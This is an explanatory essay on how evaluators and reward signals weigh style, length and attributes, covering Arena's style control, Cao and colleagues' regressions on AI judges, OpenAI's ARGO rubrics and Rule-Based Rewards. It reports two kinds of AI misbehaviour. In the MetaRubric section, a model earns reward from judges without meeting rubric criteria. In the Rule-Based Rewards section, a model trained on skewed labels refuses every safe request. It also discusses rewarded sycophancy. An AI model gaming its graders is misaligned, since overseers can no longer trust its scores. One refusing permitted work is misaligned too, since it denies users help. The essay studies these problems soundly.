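In both cases, a regression that measures only length gives it a weight of about 0.5. The correction then subtracts 0.5 × 1 from A's advantage, which leaves the two models equal. This is right for the voters who like length for its own sake, but for the others it removes everything that made A better.

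An evaluator can't tell from the votes alone which group of voters produced them. One way to find out is to add an independent measure of completeness to the regression, which works as long as length and completeness don't always rise together. If the voters cared only about completeness, the weight on length would then fall to zero. Varying length deliberately, as in conjoint analysis, would also help.

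LMSYS concedes in its post that the analysis is observational, and gives the example of a worked explanation, which makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. It planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly. Chen and colleagues warn of the same problem with sentiment, since a positive tone may go with better answers.

Dubois and colleagues say that AlpacaEval's corrected score makes a simplifying assumption, that one wants to compare the models as if their answers were equally long. This makes the meaning of the score clear, but equal length isn't the right standard for every question. Someone who asks for a full contract needs a long answer, and a model that habitually writes half a contract shouldn't get credit for what it would have achieved at full length.

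### Deciding which weights are biases

The regression can measure how much voters reward a feature but can't determine whether they should. LMSYS writes that "the definition of a confounder is to some extent up to our interpretation." Nearly everyone would agree that a few features are confounders. For example, a response isn't better because it appears on the left, so Arena loses nothing by removing that effect.

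The advantage for models from the same company is less clear. Users may be used to that company's style, but such a model may also be better at continuing a conversation that a related model began. Formatting is also ambiguous, because its value depends on the task. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, but bold text is out of place in a letter of condolence. Arena reported in August 2025 that it had returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary method, without style control, after noticing that style affected votes differently in search.

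Refusals are the hardest case. LMSYS mentions words associated with refusal as one possible style feature. Removing their effect would help cautious models whether or not the requests they refused were harmful. Voters' annoyance is fair criticism when a model refuses a harmless request, such as how to bake a cake, but a poor guide when it refuses to explain how to build a weapon. Movva and colleagues partly avoid this problem by changing only the pairs where the refusal feature is strongest, after checking that those requests were harmful. A single weight on refusals treats all refusals alike unless the regression also includes how harmful the request is.

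The builders' main reply is openness. LMSYS released its votes and code so that others could try different controls, and in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* Arena commits to publishing its ranking code, part of its data and a log of every change in method. Anyone who thinks formatting is a virtue can therefore remove the control for it and see how the ranking changes. But most readers will look at the default ranking, so Arena's choice of what to correct for still matters a great deal.

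Any bias toward length and formatting in the votes may also matter beyond the leaderboard. Since July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the company has also ranked models with reward models built on millions of user votes. The length term in a logistic regression can be deleted with one line of code, but a neural network trained on the same votes has no such term unless its designers build one in, and it may learn to reward length and formatting along with the other qualities voters prefer.

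## Twenty-one AI judges and weights on 87 attributes

An AI judge that gives only an overall verdict has no length term to delete either. Cao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, estimated explicit weights for such judges by asking them for many atomic judgments and then running a regression. They used 21 judges, 87 criteria (which they call attributes) and 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources.

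One set of weights was fitted to each judge's own overall verdicts and another to outside labels, such as human preferences. The main fits to the judges' verdicts pool all 17 sources, while the fits to outside labels have separate weights for each source.

### 182.7 million comparisons

The judges range from a model with 0.8 billion parameters to Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion. For each pair of responses, a judge chose the better one overall and, in separate requests, the one with more of each attribute, such as factual accuracy, empathy or formatting. Having more of an attribute isn't always good, since the list includes harmfulness and sycophancy.

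AI judges often favour a response because of its position, so Cao and colleagues asked each attribute question twice, with the responses in either order. With 50,013 pairs, 21 judges and 87 attributes, that makes about 182.7 million requests. An attribute counts as +1 or −1 if the judge named the same response both times, and as 0 otherwise. A zero can therefore mean that the responses are alike or that the judge contradicted itself. On average, the judges gave a consistent answer on verbosity for 65% of pairs, but on factual accuracy for only 40% and on the correctness of the final answer for 35%. If the responses really differed in many of the pairs scored 0, the regression will underestimate how much correctness matters, as it does for any noisy score.

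The two smallest judges picked the option in the second position about 80% of the time. Cao and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis of judges' own verdicts, which covers the other 19 judges.

### How far the judges agree on attributes

When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attributes, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. Cao and colleagues call this a "hidden consensus" and found something similar in a small study with seven people. For example, on a question about which type of stand mixer to buy, all seven found one answer more concise and the other more vivid, but their overall votes split three to three, with one abstention. If people or models see the same differences but choose different winners, they presumably disagree about what matters, which is what weights are meant to capture.

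But the 85.9% agreement covers only attributes on which both judges were consistent across the two orders. When the judges chose different winners, about 22% of attributes met that condition. With a single reading of each attribute, agreement falls to 76.5%, no better than the 76.7% for overall verdicts. This is arguably the fairer comparison, because the judges also gave each overall verdict only once. Cao and colleagues report this check and limit their claim to attributes that both judges can settle reliably.

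Judges also tend to agree less on the attributes that best predict the verdicts. Among judges who chose different winners, agreement was 92.5% on verbosity, but only 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy. Harmfulness is an exception, with 91.5% agreement. So judges often disagree about which answer is correct, not just about how much correctness should count.

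### Weights that predict a judge's own verdicts

The first regression is a standard logistic regression on the judge's +1, −1 or 0 for each attribute, with a constant that can absorb a tendency to favour one position. It correctly predicts about 82% of a judge's verdicts on pairs left out of the fit.

To test whether the weights are reproducible, Cao and colleagues fitted them separately to two halves of the data and correlated the two sets. The correlation, r, ranged from 0.837 to 0.973 across the 19 judges. Using only half the data makes the weights noisier, so the researchers applied a standard correction, 2r/(1 + r), which raises the range to 0.911–0.986.

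The weights of two different judges had an average correlation of only 0.609. Some judges choosing more erratically than others can't fully explain this, because correlation ignores the overall size of the weights. Sampling noise isn't enough to explain it either, since the average correlation was 0.944 when Cao and colleagues simulated 19 judges with identical weights and refitted the weights.

The weights make differences between the judges easy to see. Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, puts more weight on following instructions than on correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B puts more on empathy than on correctness.

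To test whether the judges' weights differ only because they score the attributes differently, Cao and colleagues replaced each judge's scores with the majority's and fitted the weights again. The average correlation between judges was 0.575, and the predictions were almost as accurate as before. They conclude that the judges have different priorities even when the attribute scores are the same.

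This check doesn't fully separate a judge's priorities from its perception of the responses. If a judge often disagrees with the majority about which response is more accurate, the majority's scores are a noisy measure of the judge's own scores, which lowers its fitted weight on accuracy. The judge then appears to give accuracy less priority when it actually assesses the facts differently. Since the judges disagree a good deal about accuracy, some of the variation in their weights probably comes from this.

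A more direct test uses pairs where two judges agreed on at least 20 attributes and conflicted on none. The judges still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they conflicted on at least one attribute. Requiring agreement on at least 40 attributes lowers the rate from 14.5% to 7.5%, but it also changes which pairs are in the test. The remaining disagreement may come from different priorities, but Cao and colleagues note that unresolved attributes, unmeasured qualities and noise could also contribute.

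### Reproducible weights and identified weights

A reliability of 0.98 can look like proof that the data determine the weights. It isn't, and one reason is that the regression includes a penalty on large weights. It minimises

prediction error + ½ × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w₈₇²)

Suppose two attributes always point to the same response, and the verdicts are best predicted when their weights add up to 1. Weights of 1 and 0 then predict exactly as well as 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2. The regression penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 1, 0.5 and 13 for these three pairs, so it returns 0.5 and 0.5. It returns the same pair on any half of the data, so the weights are perfectly reproducible even if the judge cares only about the first attribute. *Ridge Regularization* (2020), an introduction to this type of penalty, notes that identical variables always get identical weights and that the weights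 of correlated variables shrink towards each other.

This penalty is weak on the full collection. If its setting has the usual meaning in Python software, it has about as much influence as four evenly matched comparisons per attribute, while the collection contains tens of thousands of real comparisons. It determines the weights only for attributes that almost always vary together.

The other reason, which also applied to compositional preference models, is that both halves of the data share any error that comes from the scorers or from missing attributes. In this study, comparing the fit on each judge's own scores with the fit on the majority's scores shows how much the scorer matters. The table shows average weights across the 19 judges, scaled so that a judge's typical weight has a size of 1.

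| Attribute | Judge's own scores | Majority's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer is correct | 4.29 | 3.26 |
| Good strategy | 3.20 | 3.88 |
| Well-calibrated confidence | 1.92 | 3.26 |
| Harmful | −5.71 | −2.54 |
| Contains hallucinations | −2.24 | −1.49 |

Both columns describe the same verdicts by the same judges, and both fits predict about 82% of them. Both fits are also highly reproducible, with a reliability of at least 0.87 for every judge. But the penalty for harm in the second column is less than half as large as in the first. One possible cause is that the majority's score can be +1 or −1 even if only one judge found a difference, which would add noise to a rare attribute such as harmfulness. Whatever the cause, we can't tell from the judges' verdicts which figure is closer to how heavily they penalize harm.

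The weights aren't reproducible even within a single source. When one judge's data is split in half, the weights fitted to the two halves correlate at 0.780 at best, on MT-Bench, and at only 0.225 on JudgeBench and 0.193 on IF-RewardBench, a test of following instructions. IF-RewardBench has 807 pairs, so each half has only about 400 pairs to fit 87 weights. The weights of two different judges correlate at 0.108 on IF-RewardBench, but this is almost no evidence about whether their priorities differ, because the weights from two halves of one judge's data agree so little.

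More pairs don't always solve the problem. One source has 4,000 pairs of summaries but reaches only 0.395, probably because the judges rarely gave consistent answers about how two summaries differed.

### Weights that predict outside labels

For the second kind of fit, Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute scores but replaced its verdicts with reference labels. These labels record human preferences in nine of the sources, AI preferences in two, and a benchmark's designation of the better response in the other six. The 21 judges and 17 sources gave 357 fits, each using three-quarters of the labelled pairs, with the rest held out for testing.

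Choices made with the new weights matched the labels 71.97% of the time on average, compared with 66.48% for the judges' own verdicts. Every judge improved, but the gain varied by source, with 16.50 percentage points on MT-Bench, 10.62 on Nectar and 0.11 on HelpSteer2.

On JudgeBench, where many labels depend on whether an answer is correct, average accuracy fell by 2.35 points. Of the ten judges whose own verdicts were right more than 80% of the time, nine lost accuracy. Kimi-K3's own verdicts were right 93.5% of the time, but the weighted sum of its attribute scores was right only 80.5% of the time. JudgeBench has just 154 test pairs, but a 13-point drop is still about 20 pairs. When a judge can work out the answer, a linear combination of its attribute scores evidently misses some of the information behind its verdict.

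These source-level weights are also likely to be hard to reproduce, because the training sets are small (463 to 3,361 pairs) and human preferences are usually harder to predict from the attributes than a judge's own verdicts are. The weights do improve accuracy, but that doesn't show that they are right.

### A test in which the shorter answer wins

The largest gain by far, 29.37 points, was on RM-Bench. Without that source, the average gain falls from 5.49 points to 3.99.

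*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models can recognise a correct answer when style favours a wrong one. In its opening example, a sentence about Schrödinger's cat wrongly says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". The error lowered one reward model's score only from 4.48 to 4.47, and adding another clause to the wrong sentence raised the score to 4.66.

Each correct and incorrect response in the benchmark has three versions: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings, lists or other formatting. Any correct version can be paired with any incorrect one, which gives nine pairings. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which uses the benchmark to study bias in reward models, calls three of these pairings hard because the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

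Across all nine pairings, style alone does not predict which response is correct. Someone who always picked the plainer response would be right in the three hard pairings and wrong in the three opposite ones. They would have to guess in the other three, where both responses have the same style, so they would score about 50% overall.

Cao and colleagues used only the most extreme hard pairing, in which the correct response is concise and the incorrect one is long and formatted. For the chat questions, Liu and colleagues report average lengths of 40 tokens for concise responses and 489 for long, formatted ones. The longer response was correct in only 3.8% of the pairs Cao and colleagues used, so always picking the shorter one would be right about 96% of the time, while the judges averaged 94.44% with fitted weights.

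Negative weights on length, detail and formatting are enough to produce this result, even if the judges are no better at spotting errors. The same weights would do badly on the opposite pairing, where the correct response is the long one. Cao and colleagues describe the result as adaptation to one comparison setting and report the average without it.

RM-Bench also provides some evidence that the weights fitted to judges' own verdicts reflect real preferences. Mistral-Small-24B is the only judge whose largest positive weight, using the majority's scores, is on formatting. Before reweighting, it chose the correct response in only 29.7% of these RM-Bench pairs, the lowest of the 21 judges. RM-Bench supplied only about 2% of the pairs used in that fit, so it probably isn't the main source of the large formatting weight.

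### When longer answers win and when they lose

The style effect in RM-Bench is deliberate, but similar reversals occur elsewhere. Cao and colleagues measured how often picking the response that a judge rated more verbose matched the label. For the median judge, the match rate was 79% in Nectar and 27% in PPE Best-of-K. Picking the more concise response gave rates of 34% and 78%. These are match rates for one attribute at a time, not fitted weights, so they include the effects of anything that tends to accompany length.

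The labels in the two sources record different things. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Nectar contains seven responses to each prompt, written by various models and ranked by GPT-4. Frick, Li and colleagues built PPE Best-of-K, described in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), from questions with checkable answers. They drew 32 responses to each question from a single model and labelled each one correct or incorrect, using methods such as running code the model wrote.

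The labels in PPE Best-of-K record whether answers are correct, not which ones people preferred. If a regression on these labels gave verbosity a negative weight, it would mean that incorrect answers tended to be wordier, not that anyone values brevity. One reason may be that models write more when they have trouble answering. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that, among a reasoning model's attempts at the same question, those with shorter chains of thought were much more likely to be correct. The models in PPE Best-of-K are older and don't produce such chains, so the comparison is only approximate.

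The 27% probably also exaggerates how strongly length predicts a wrong answer. Frick and colleagues tested a baseline that scores responses by length alone, and it ranked the correct response higher 46% of the time on average, not far from chance. It did much worse only on coding questions, at 31%. The 27% covers only pairs on which a judge twice named the same response as more verbose, and a judge may call an answer verbose because it is padded rather than simply because it is long.

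In Nectar, the responses come from different models, and the better models may have written longer answers. GPT-4 may also rate longer answers higher regardless of quality. Either would make verbosity a good predictor.

A weight therefore depends on what the labels record and which responses the dataset compares, as well as on anyone's values. A developer who fitted weights to Nectar might conclude that people want longer answers, even though GPT-4 produced the labels. Using those weights to choose between attempts at a coding problem could favour code that doesn't work. Correctness is safer to generalise about, since picking the response with the more correct final answer beat chance in all 17 sources.

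Pooling the sources hides these reversals. Across all sources, 84 of the 87 attributes predicted the preferred response more often than not, including both verbosity (58.7%) and conciseness (54.7%), and both confidence (65.2%) and expressing uncertainty (55.7%). Opposite attributes can both exceed 50% because each figure covers a different set of pairs. A halo effect may also contribute.

### Similar accuracy from different weights

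If the preferred response has more of nearly every attribute, many different weightings will choose it. In an experiment that illustrates this, Cao and colleagues replaced each judge's weights with those of one other judge, Qwen3.5-27B, but kept the judge's own attribute scores. The share of the judge's verdicts that the model predicted fell only from 82.2% to 79.9%, even though the weights of different judges are often far apart.

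Replacing the attribute scores and keeping the weights led to a drop of 8.3 points. Cao and colleagues warn against concluding from this that perception matters more than priorities, because the two replacements aren't comparable in size. Replacing the scores changes a number for every pair and attribute, while replacing the weights changes only 87 numbers.

Another experiment used the outside labels. For four judges, Cao and colleagues took the six attributes with the largest weights on each source and fitted new weights to those six alone. Separately, they listed the six as a rubric in the judge's instructions and let it reach its own verdict. The table gives each method's accuracy, followed in brackets by the cosine similarity between its weights and those of the full fit, scaled so that 100 means the same proportions. For the first two columns, they inferred the weights from the judge's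 verdicts.

| Judge | No adaptation | Six-item rubric | Six fitted weights | 87 fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79% (59) | 66.83% (54) | 68.58% (57) | 69.49% (100) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74% (60) | 68.14% (74) | 70.94% (59) | 71.58% (100) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79% (51) | 73.33% (72) | 73.26% (57) | 74.29% (100) |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91% (70) | 68.07% (72) | 70.69% (60) | 72.04% (100) |

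For Qwen3.5-4B, using six weights instead of 87 lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, although the similarity between the two sets is only 57. Some of the difference is automatic, because the smaller fit sets the other 81 weights to zero. But at a similarity of 57, those 81 attributes could hold up to two-thirds of the total squared weight in the full fit. The two sets would therefore give readers very different pictures of what the labels reward, and accuracy gives little reason to prefer either.

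Higher accuracy doesn't reliably mean weights closer to the target either. The rubric made Qwen3.5-4B more accurate, but its weights moved away from the target. The other three judges' weights moved closer, by 20 points in one case and only 2 in another. Before any adaptation, Qwen3.5-27B had the highest accuracy of the four and the weights least like its target.

The inferred weights warrant some caution because Cao and colleagues calculated them from attribute scores that the judges gave without the rubric. Those scores predicted the verdicts less well once the rubric was in place. For Qwen3.5-4B, the figure fell from 77.10% to 74.20%. The rubric may have changed how the judge read the responses, which would shift the inferred weights even if the judge's priorities stayed the same.

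### Reweighting as a way to steer a judge

Cao and colleagues recommend reweighting mainly as an open way to adapt a judge that needs few resources. They compared it with fine-tuning, which means training the judge itself on the labels. With 256 labels per source, reweighting was more accurate for all four judges, by 1.50 to 5.35 points. They suggest this is because a label shows which response to prefer but not which attribute judgments or priorities should change. A few hundred labels therefore give fine-tuning little information, whereas reweighting has only 87 numbers to learn. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better for three of the four judges.

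Reweighting also keeps the priorities visible. A developer can read the weights, lower one and recalculate every score without retraining or rerunning the judge. Cao and colleagues argue that developers should state which attributes a judge should prioritise and how it should resolve conflicts between them, because a more accurate reading of responses does not determine whose standards the judge should apply.

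This argument doesn't depend on the weights being identified. A developer who wants length to count for less can reduce the weight on verbosity and check whether shorter responses win more often. But with 87 overlapping attributes, changing one weight gives less control than it seems to. Setting the verbosity weight to zero leaves elaboration, detail and breadth in place, and all of them may reward longer answers, so the developer would have to adjust the whole group and test the result. The lack of identification does matter a great deal if the aim is to learn what the people who provided the labels value.

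Cao and colleagues say their main limitation is that their model is linear and uses the same weights for every question in a source. Judges may weigh attributes differently from one question to the next, or the value of one attribute may depend on another. For example, detail helps in a tutorial but hurts in an answer to a yes-or-no question. If a source contains equal numbers of both kinds of request, the regression could give detail a weight near zero, even though it matters in every answer.

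They think this may be why fine-tuning performs better when labels are plentiful, and they propose weights that change with context as a next step. Such a model could describe judges better, but it would have more weights to estimate, and most individual sources already have too little data to estimate 87 weights reproducibly.

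## OpenAI's rubrics learned from reward models

Cao and colleagues chose their 87 criteria in advance and estimated only the weights. Sodhi and colleagues (March 2026) learned the criteria and the priorities together, as a written rubric. Their method, ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), searches for the rubric text that makes an AI judge agree as closely as possible with a reward model trained on human preferences. The rubric is meant to describe what the reward model scores highly.

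### How the search works

The judge is a reasoning model that stays the same throughout. It reads a rubric, a prompt and two responses, and its verdicts give a probability q that the first response is better. The reward model gives its own probability p for the same pair. ARGO looks for the rubric with the smallest average gap between the two, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

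gap = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The gap is zero when p and q are equal. If the reward model gives the first response a 90% chance and the judge gives it 10%, the gap is 1.76. With 55% and 45%, the gap is 0.02, although the judge picks the wrong winner both times. The search therefore concentrates on pairs where the reward model has a clear preference. Sodhi and colleagues report their results as accuracy, which counts one error in both examples.

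A second language model writes the rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to write better ones. Each round has four steps:

1. The writer produces several candidate rubrics, usually with criteria, descriptions and a scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of training pairs. A rubric scores well if the judge's verdicts match the reward model's.
3. A training update makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
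4. The system rewrites the writer's prompt to include what worked and what didn't in the last round.

A rubric is a text, not a set of linear regression weights on a fixed list of criteria, and very different texts can lead a judge to the same verdicts. Sodhi and colleagues published excerpts from one of the top-scoring rubrics for each reward model, and others that scored about as well may have had different priorities.

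The best rubric also depends on the judge. Suppose the reward model gives accuracy a weight of 1. A judge that would give it 2 without any instructions will agree with the reward model more under a rubric that calls for leniency about errors. A judge that would give it 0.5 needs a rubric that stresses accuracy. Both rubrics describe the same reward model, but a reader would draw opposite conclusions about it. Parts of the published rubrics look like corrections to a judge. One has a table of "correction heuristics", which allow an answer in the wrong language if it is fluent and natural enough.

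### General users and policy experts

Sodhi and colleagues learned rubrics from two reward models. One was trained on the preferences of people similar to ChatGPT's general users, and the other on those of experts who know OpenAI's policies better.

| | General users | Policy experts |
|---|---|---|
| First category | Addressing the request directly | Giving exactly what was requested, with few extras |
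| Place of accuracy | Fourth of eight categories | Second of six |
| Tone | Warm, confident and affirming | Natural, without excessive validation |
| Uncertainty | Penalises refusing to guess when the user invites speculation | Prefers a short refusal or a targeted question to invented details |
| Unrequested suggestions | Welcome when relevant | Brief, and only after the main answer |

In the general users' rubric, concrete deliverables such as code, lists and steps rank second and are "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". The rubric also favours accepting the user's premise and confirming it confidently, like the preferences for agreement and confidence in the earlier studies. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on such preferences could produce a model that confidently delivers what people ask for, but with errors that only show up on closer review.

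The phrase about inaccuracies may partly be a correction, though, for a judge that was stricter about small errors than the reward model.

The groups also saw different prompts and responses, as Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge, so the contrast between them doesn't reflect values alone. The experts' rubrics penalise responses that claim to have sent an email, and early versions also penalise leftover citation placeholders. Such criteria improve agreement only if some responses have these faults, and the general users may have seen few such responses. The experts also knew the policies, so their preference for refusals of under 60 words may reflect what OpenAI wants from its models more than what they themselves like.

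*From Preference Data to Personalization* found a similar contrast between public datasets. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter, LMArena voters chose the more validating response 23.4 percentage points more often than the less validating one. In Community Alignment, the difference was −2.3 points. The paper attributes such differences to who is asked, which examples they see and what they are told to judge. OpenAI could easily remove part of the effect of different examples by having both reward models score the same pairs and learning a rubric from each. To remove the rest, both groups of people would have to rate the same pairs.

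A third rubric came from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of how web pages look. The rubric gives the most weight to content quality, layout and typography, and less to whether the page works. In one example, the reward model gave a higher score to a better-looking page with broken buttons. This matters to anyone planning to train a web-design model on this reward, but it isn't surprising, since the raters were comparing aesthetics.

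The high weight on content is harder to explain, because the two pages in each pair had the same content, and comparisons can't determine the weight of a criterion that never varies.

### From caps to percentages to no weights

The experts' rubric changed a great deal over 1,000 training steps. In the first 200, the rubrics relied on caps and overrides. For example, a response with instructions that facilitate harm or with invented citations could score no more than 3 overall.

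Percentage weights appeared between steps 200 and 599. Task fulfilment got 30%, accuracy 20%, following instructions and concision 15% each, clarity 10%, and tone and safety 5% each. Unlike a cap, a 5% weight lets an unsafe response score highly. A response with zero for safety and full marks for everything else scores 9.5 out of 10, while a refusal with zero for task fulfilment scores at most 7. The rubric switched to a separate "safety profile" for sensitive topics, which may have prevented this result, but only when the judge recognised the topic as sensitive.

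From step 600 on, most of the caps and weights were gone. The rubric in the table above is from this phase. It describes what to look for and mostly leaves the judge to decide how to balance the criteria.

Agreement with the reward model rose sharply twice, roughly when one phase gave way to the next. Sodhi and colleagues explain that the early overrides were brittle and easy to misapply, and that simpler rubrics generalised better. This is plausible, because a single mistake with an override can reverse a verdict. For example, a judge might score two responses 8 and 6 but wrongly cap the better one at 3. Fixed percentages have a different weakness in that they can't adapt to each question, which Cao and colleagues also saw in their own model.

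But the weights also disappeared because of what the search optimises. The objective measures only agreement, so making trade-offs readable to a person doesn't in itself improve a rubric's score. The objective favours dropping the weights if stating them lowers agreement even slightly, and doesn't favour keeping them if they make no difference. The final rubric is simpler than the early ones but less informative in one respect. It shows that accuracy and concision both count, but not how large an error a concise answer can contain and still win, so the judge now makes that trade-off implicitly.

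One run can't show that dropping the weights caused the improvement. The criteria and their wording changed at the same time, and the writer had more practice. The feedback step may also have reinforced a style that happened to do well early. A direct test would add weights to the final rubric, measure agreement again and repeat this over several runs.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the weights because it kept the criteria and the judge's answers fixed and changed only how the scores were combined. No method was consistently better, and an alternative weighting of a flat list gained only 0.27 percentage points with one judge. But the standard method already used importance scores from 1 to 5, so the test doesn't show what happens when a judge gets no weights.

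*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), compared ways of scoring single answers on four expert-graded benchmarks. Giving the judge the whole rubric at once was most accurate, while splitting it by criterion did consistently worse. This supports letting the judge combine the criteria, at least when scoring single answers. The evidence is mixed for choices between two responses, since Cao and colleagues found that fitted weights beat a written rubric with the same six attributes for three of their four judges.

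### Are smoother labels truer?

Sodhi and colleagues also trained rubrics directly on the general users' raw choices. These reached about 64% accuracy, compared with about 76% for rubrics trained on the reward model's labels. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in people's choices and so gives the rubrics a cleaner signal.

The higher figure doesn't mean that those rubrics describe users better. If both figures measure agreement with the reward model, the rubrics trained on its labels had an obvious advantage. If each figure measures agreement with the kind of label used in training, a single rubric could produce both. Suppose that the reward model always picks the response most users prefer, and that an average of 77% of users side with the majority. A rubric that matches the reward model on 76% of pairs, regardless of how divided the users are, then matches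 a randomly chosen user this often:

0.76 × 0.77 + 0.24 × 0.23 = 0.64

In that case the whole gap comes from users disagreeing with one another.

Smoothing helps when disagreement comes from careless mistakes, but much of it has other causes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. More than three-quarters of these disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. Reward models' scores tended to obscure this division. One model gave its favoured response an average probability of 84% when annotators agreed and 76% when most had called the pair a tie. A rubric fitted to such probabilities would make contested preferences look settled.

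A reward model can also add its own biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The preferences of four open reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices but at −0.12 with people's. OpenAI's reward models may be better, but the result shows that a reward model can label responses consistently and still make systematic errors.

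Those reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, which was about half the time, while AI judges chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs. A rubric may therefore have to discourage flattery just to bring the judge down to the reward model's level, and a reader could mistake that correction for a sign that the reward model strongly penalizes flattery.

In one comparison, it hardly mattered whether the labels came from humans or AI. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write criteria to explain individual preferences, check them against the labels and condense them into a short rubric, which took only 70 pairs. With a small judge, rubrics from human labels averaged 84.60% on four benchmarks and rubrics from AI labels averaged 84.42%. The same judge scored 81.84% without a rubric, so most of the accuracy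 came from the judge itself and the labels had little room to make a difference.

ARGO mainly aims to describe the reward model, so the reward model's labels are the right ones to use. To find out whether a rubric also describes the users, OpenAI would have to test both sets of rubrics on the same held-out user choices.

### Using a learned rubric as a reward

Unlike a bare score, the general users' rubric lets a developer see the preference for unquestioned premises and act on it before training. Sodhi and colleagues suggest collecting new data, retraining the reward model or adding another signal, such as a test of whether a web page works. But if the developer uses the rubric unedited as a reward, it will pass on the priorities it was fitted to reproduce, and a closer fit will pass on more of them.

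*From Preference Data to Personalization* provides some evidence that the priorities written into a rubric affect the trained model. The researchers chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each value, they trained one small Llama model on a rubric that emphasised it and another on a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately with users in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% for models trained on the opposing rubrics. The gap is modest, but it had grown from 0.34 points after 10 steps and was still growing. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

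However, a learned rubric doesn't necessarily carry every bias of a neural reward model. Xie and colleagues used their rubric to label training data for a 7-billion-parameter model. Correcting for style raised that model's win rate on one benchmark from 54.2% to 57.0%, but lowered the win rate of a model trained with a neural reward model from 55.1% to 50.3%. Xie and colleagues attribute the result to criteria such as clarity and conciseness, which discourage padding.

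Developers could edit a rubric to correct an unwanted priority, but Sodhi and colleagues say it is still unclear how reliably an edit would change the trained model as intended. They call for experiments in which researchers edit a learned rubric, train a model on it and check for new problems.

Gaebler and colleagues, who cite ARGO, have since run a similar experiment with numerical weights. They asked models to rate the same poem or mathematical solution after the user said they liked or disliked it. Increasing the penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models they trained, including for arguments, which were left out of the training. Changing the weights on political argument also shifted the models' political lean as intended. A higher reward for helpfulness had side effects, making responses more harmful and moving some models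 towards more liberal positions.

This is encouraging but doesn't settle the question for ARGO. Gaebler and colleagues changed numbers in a weighted sum, whereas changing one sentence of a written rubric could affect how the judge reads the others. They also trained each model on the best responses from a fixed pool, which gives the model less opportunity to exploit the scoring than reinforcement learning does.

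A model trained with reinforcement learning may learn to earn credit for a clear criterion without meeting it. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained a model on medical questions and found that its reward kept rising while three stronger judges found that it met fewer of the rubric's criteria. In one case, a criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only mentioned that guidelines vary by region, but the judge gave it credit. When Fan and Yoon deleted the required content from responses that had earned credit, two judges still gave credit 82.0% and 69.8% of the time. If OpenAI added a criterion for admitting uncertainty to the general users' rubric, a model might likewise learn to add a stock disclaimer and keep guessing.

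## Rule-Based Rewards: weights fitted to a written ranking

OpenAI had earlier fitted weights to a ranking derived from written rules rather than from anyone's overall preference. The method, called Rule-Based Rewards, is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used it since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works.

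They turned to rules partly because models kept learning unintended behaviour from human labels. In one experiment, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

In another case, annotators who knew OpenAI's policies well rated responses to safety-related prompts, and a model trained on their ratings refused every safe request in the test set. The annotators hadn't wanted this, but only a third of the safe prompts came with an example of a bad refusal, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Although these ratings made up only about 1% of the reward model's data, the imbalance led it to score refusing almost as high as helping. The researchers had to add bad refusals by hand and train the model again.

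### From a policy to a ranking

The policy assigns each request one of three response types. A request for malware gets a hard refusal, which is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. Someone who talks about harming themselves gets a soft refusal, which is more sympathetic and gently encourages them to seek help. The model should comply with everything else, including requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to steal a base in baseball.

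A language model, the grader, answers narrow yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it contains an apology, criticises the user or includes disallowed content. The features are the grader's probabilities of "yes", plus five more that combine the answers into classes ranging from "ideal" to "disallowed". This gives 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance. The weighted sum of the features is then added to the score from an existing reward model:

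total reward = reward model's score + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

The existing reward model was trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, and its data included no unsafe requests. On prompts that call for a hard refusal, its scores hardly separated perfect refusals from disallowed answers.

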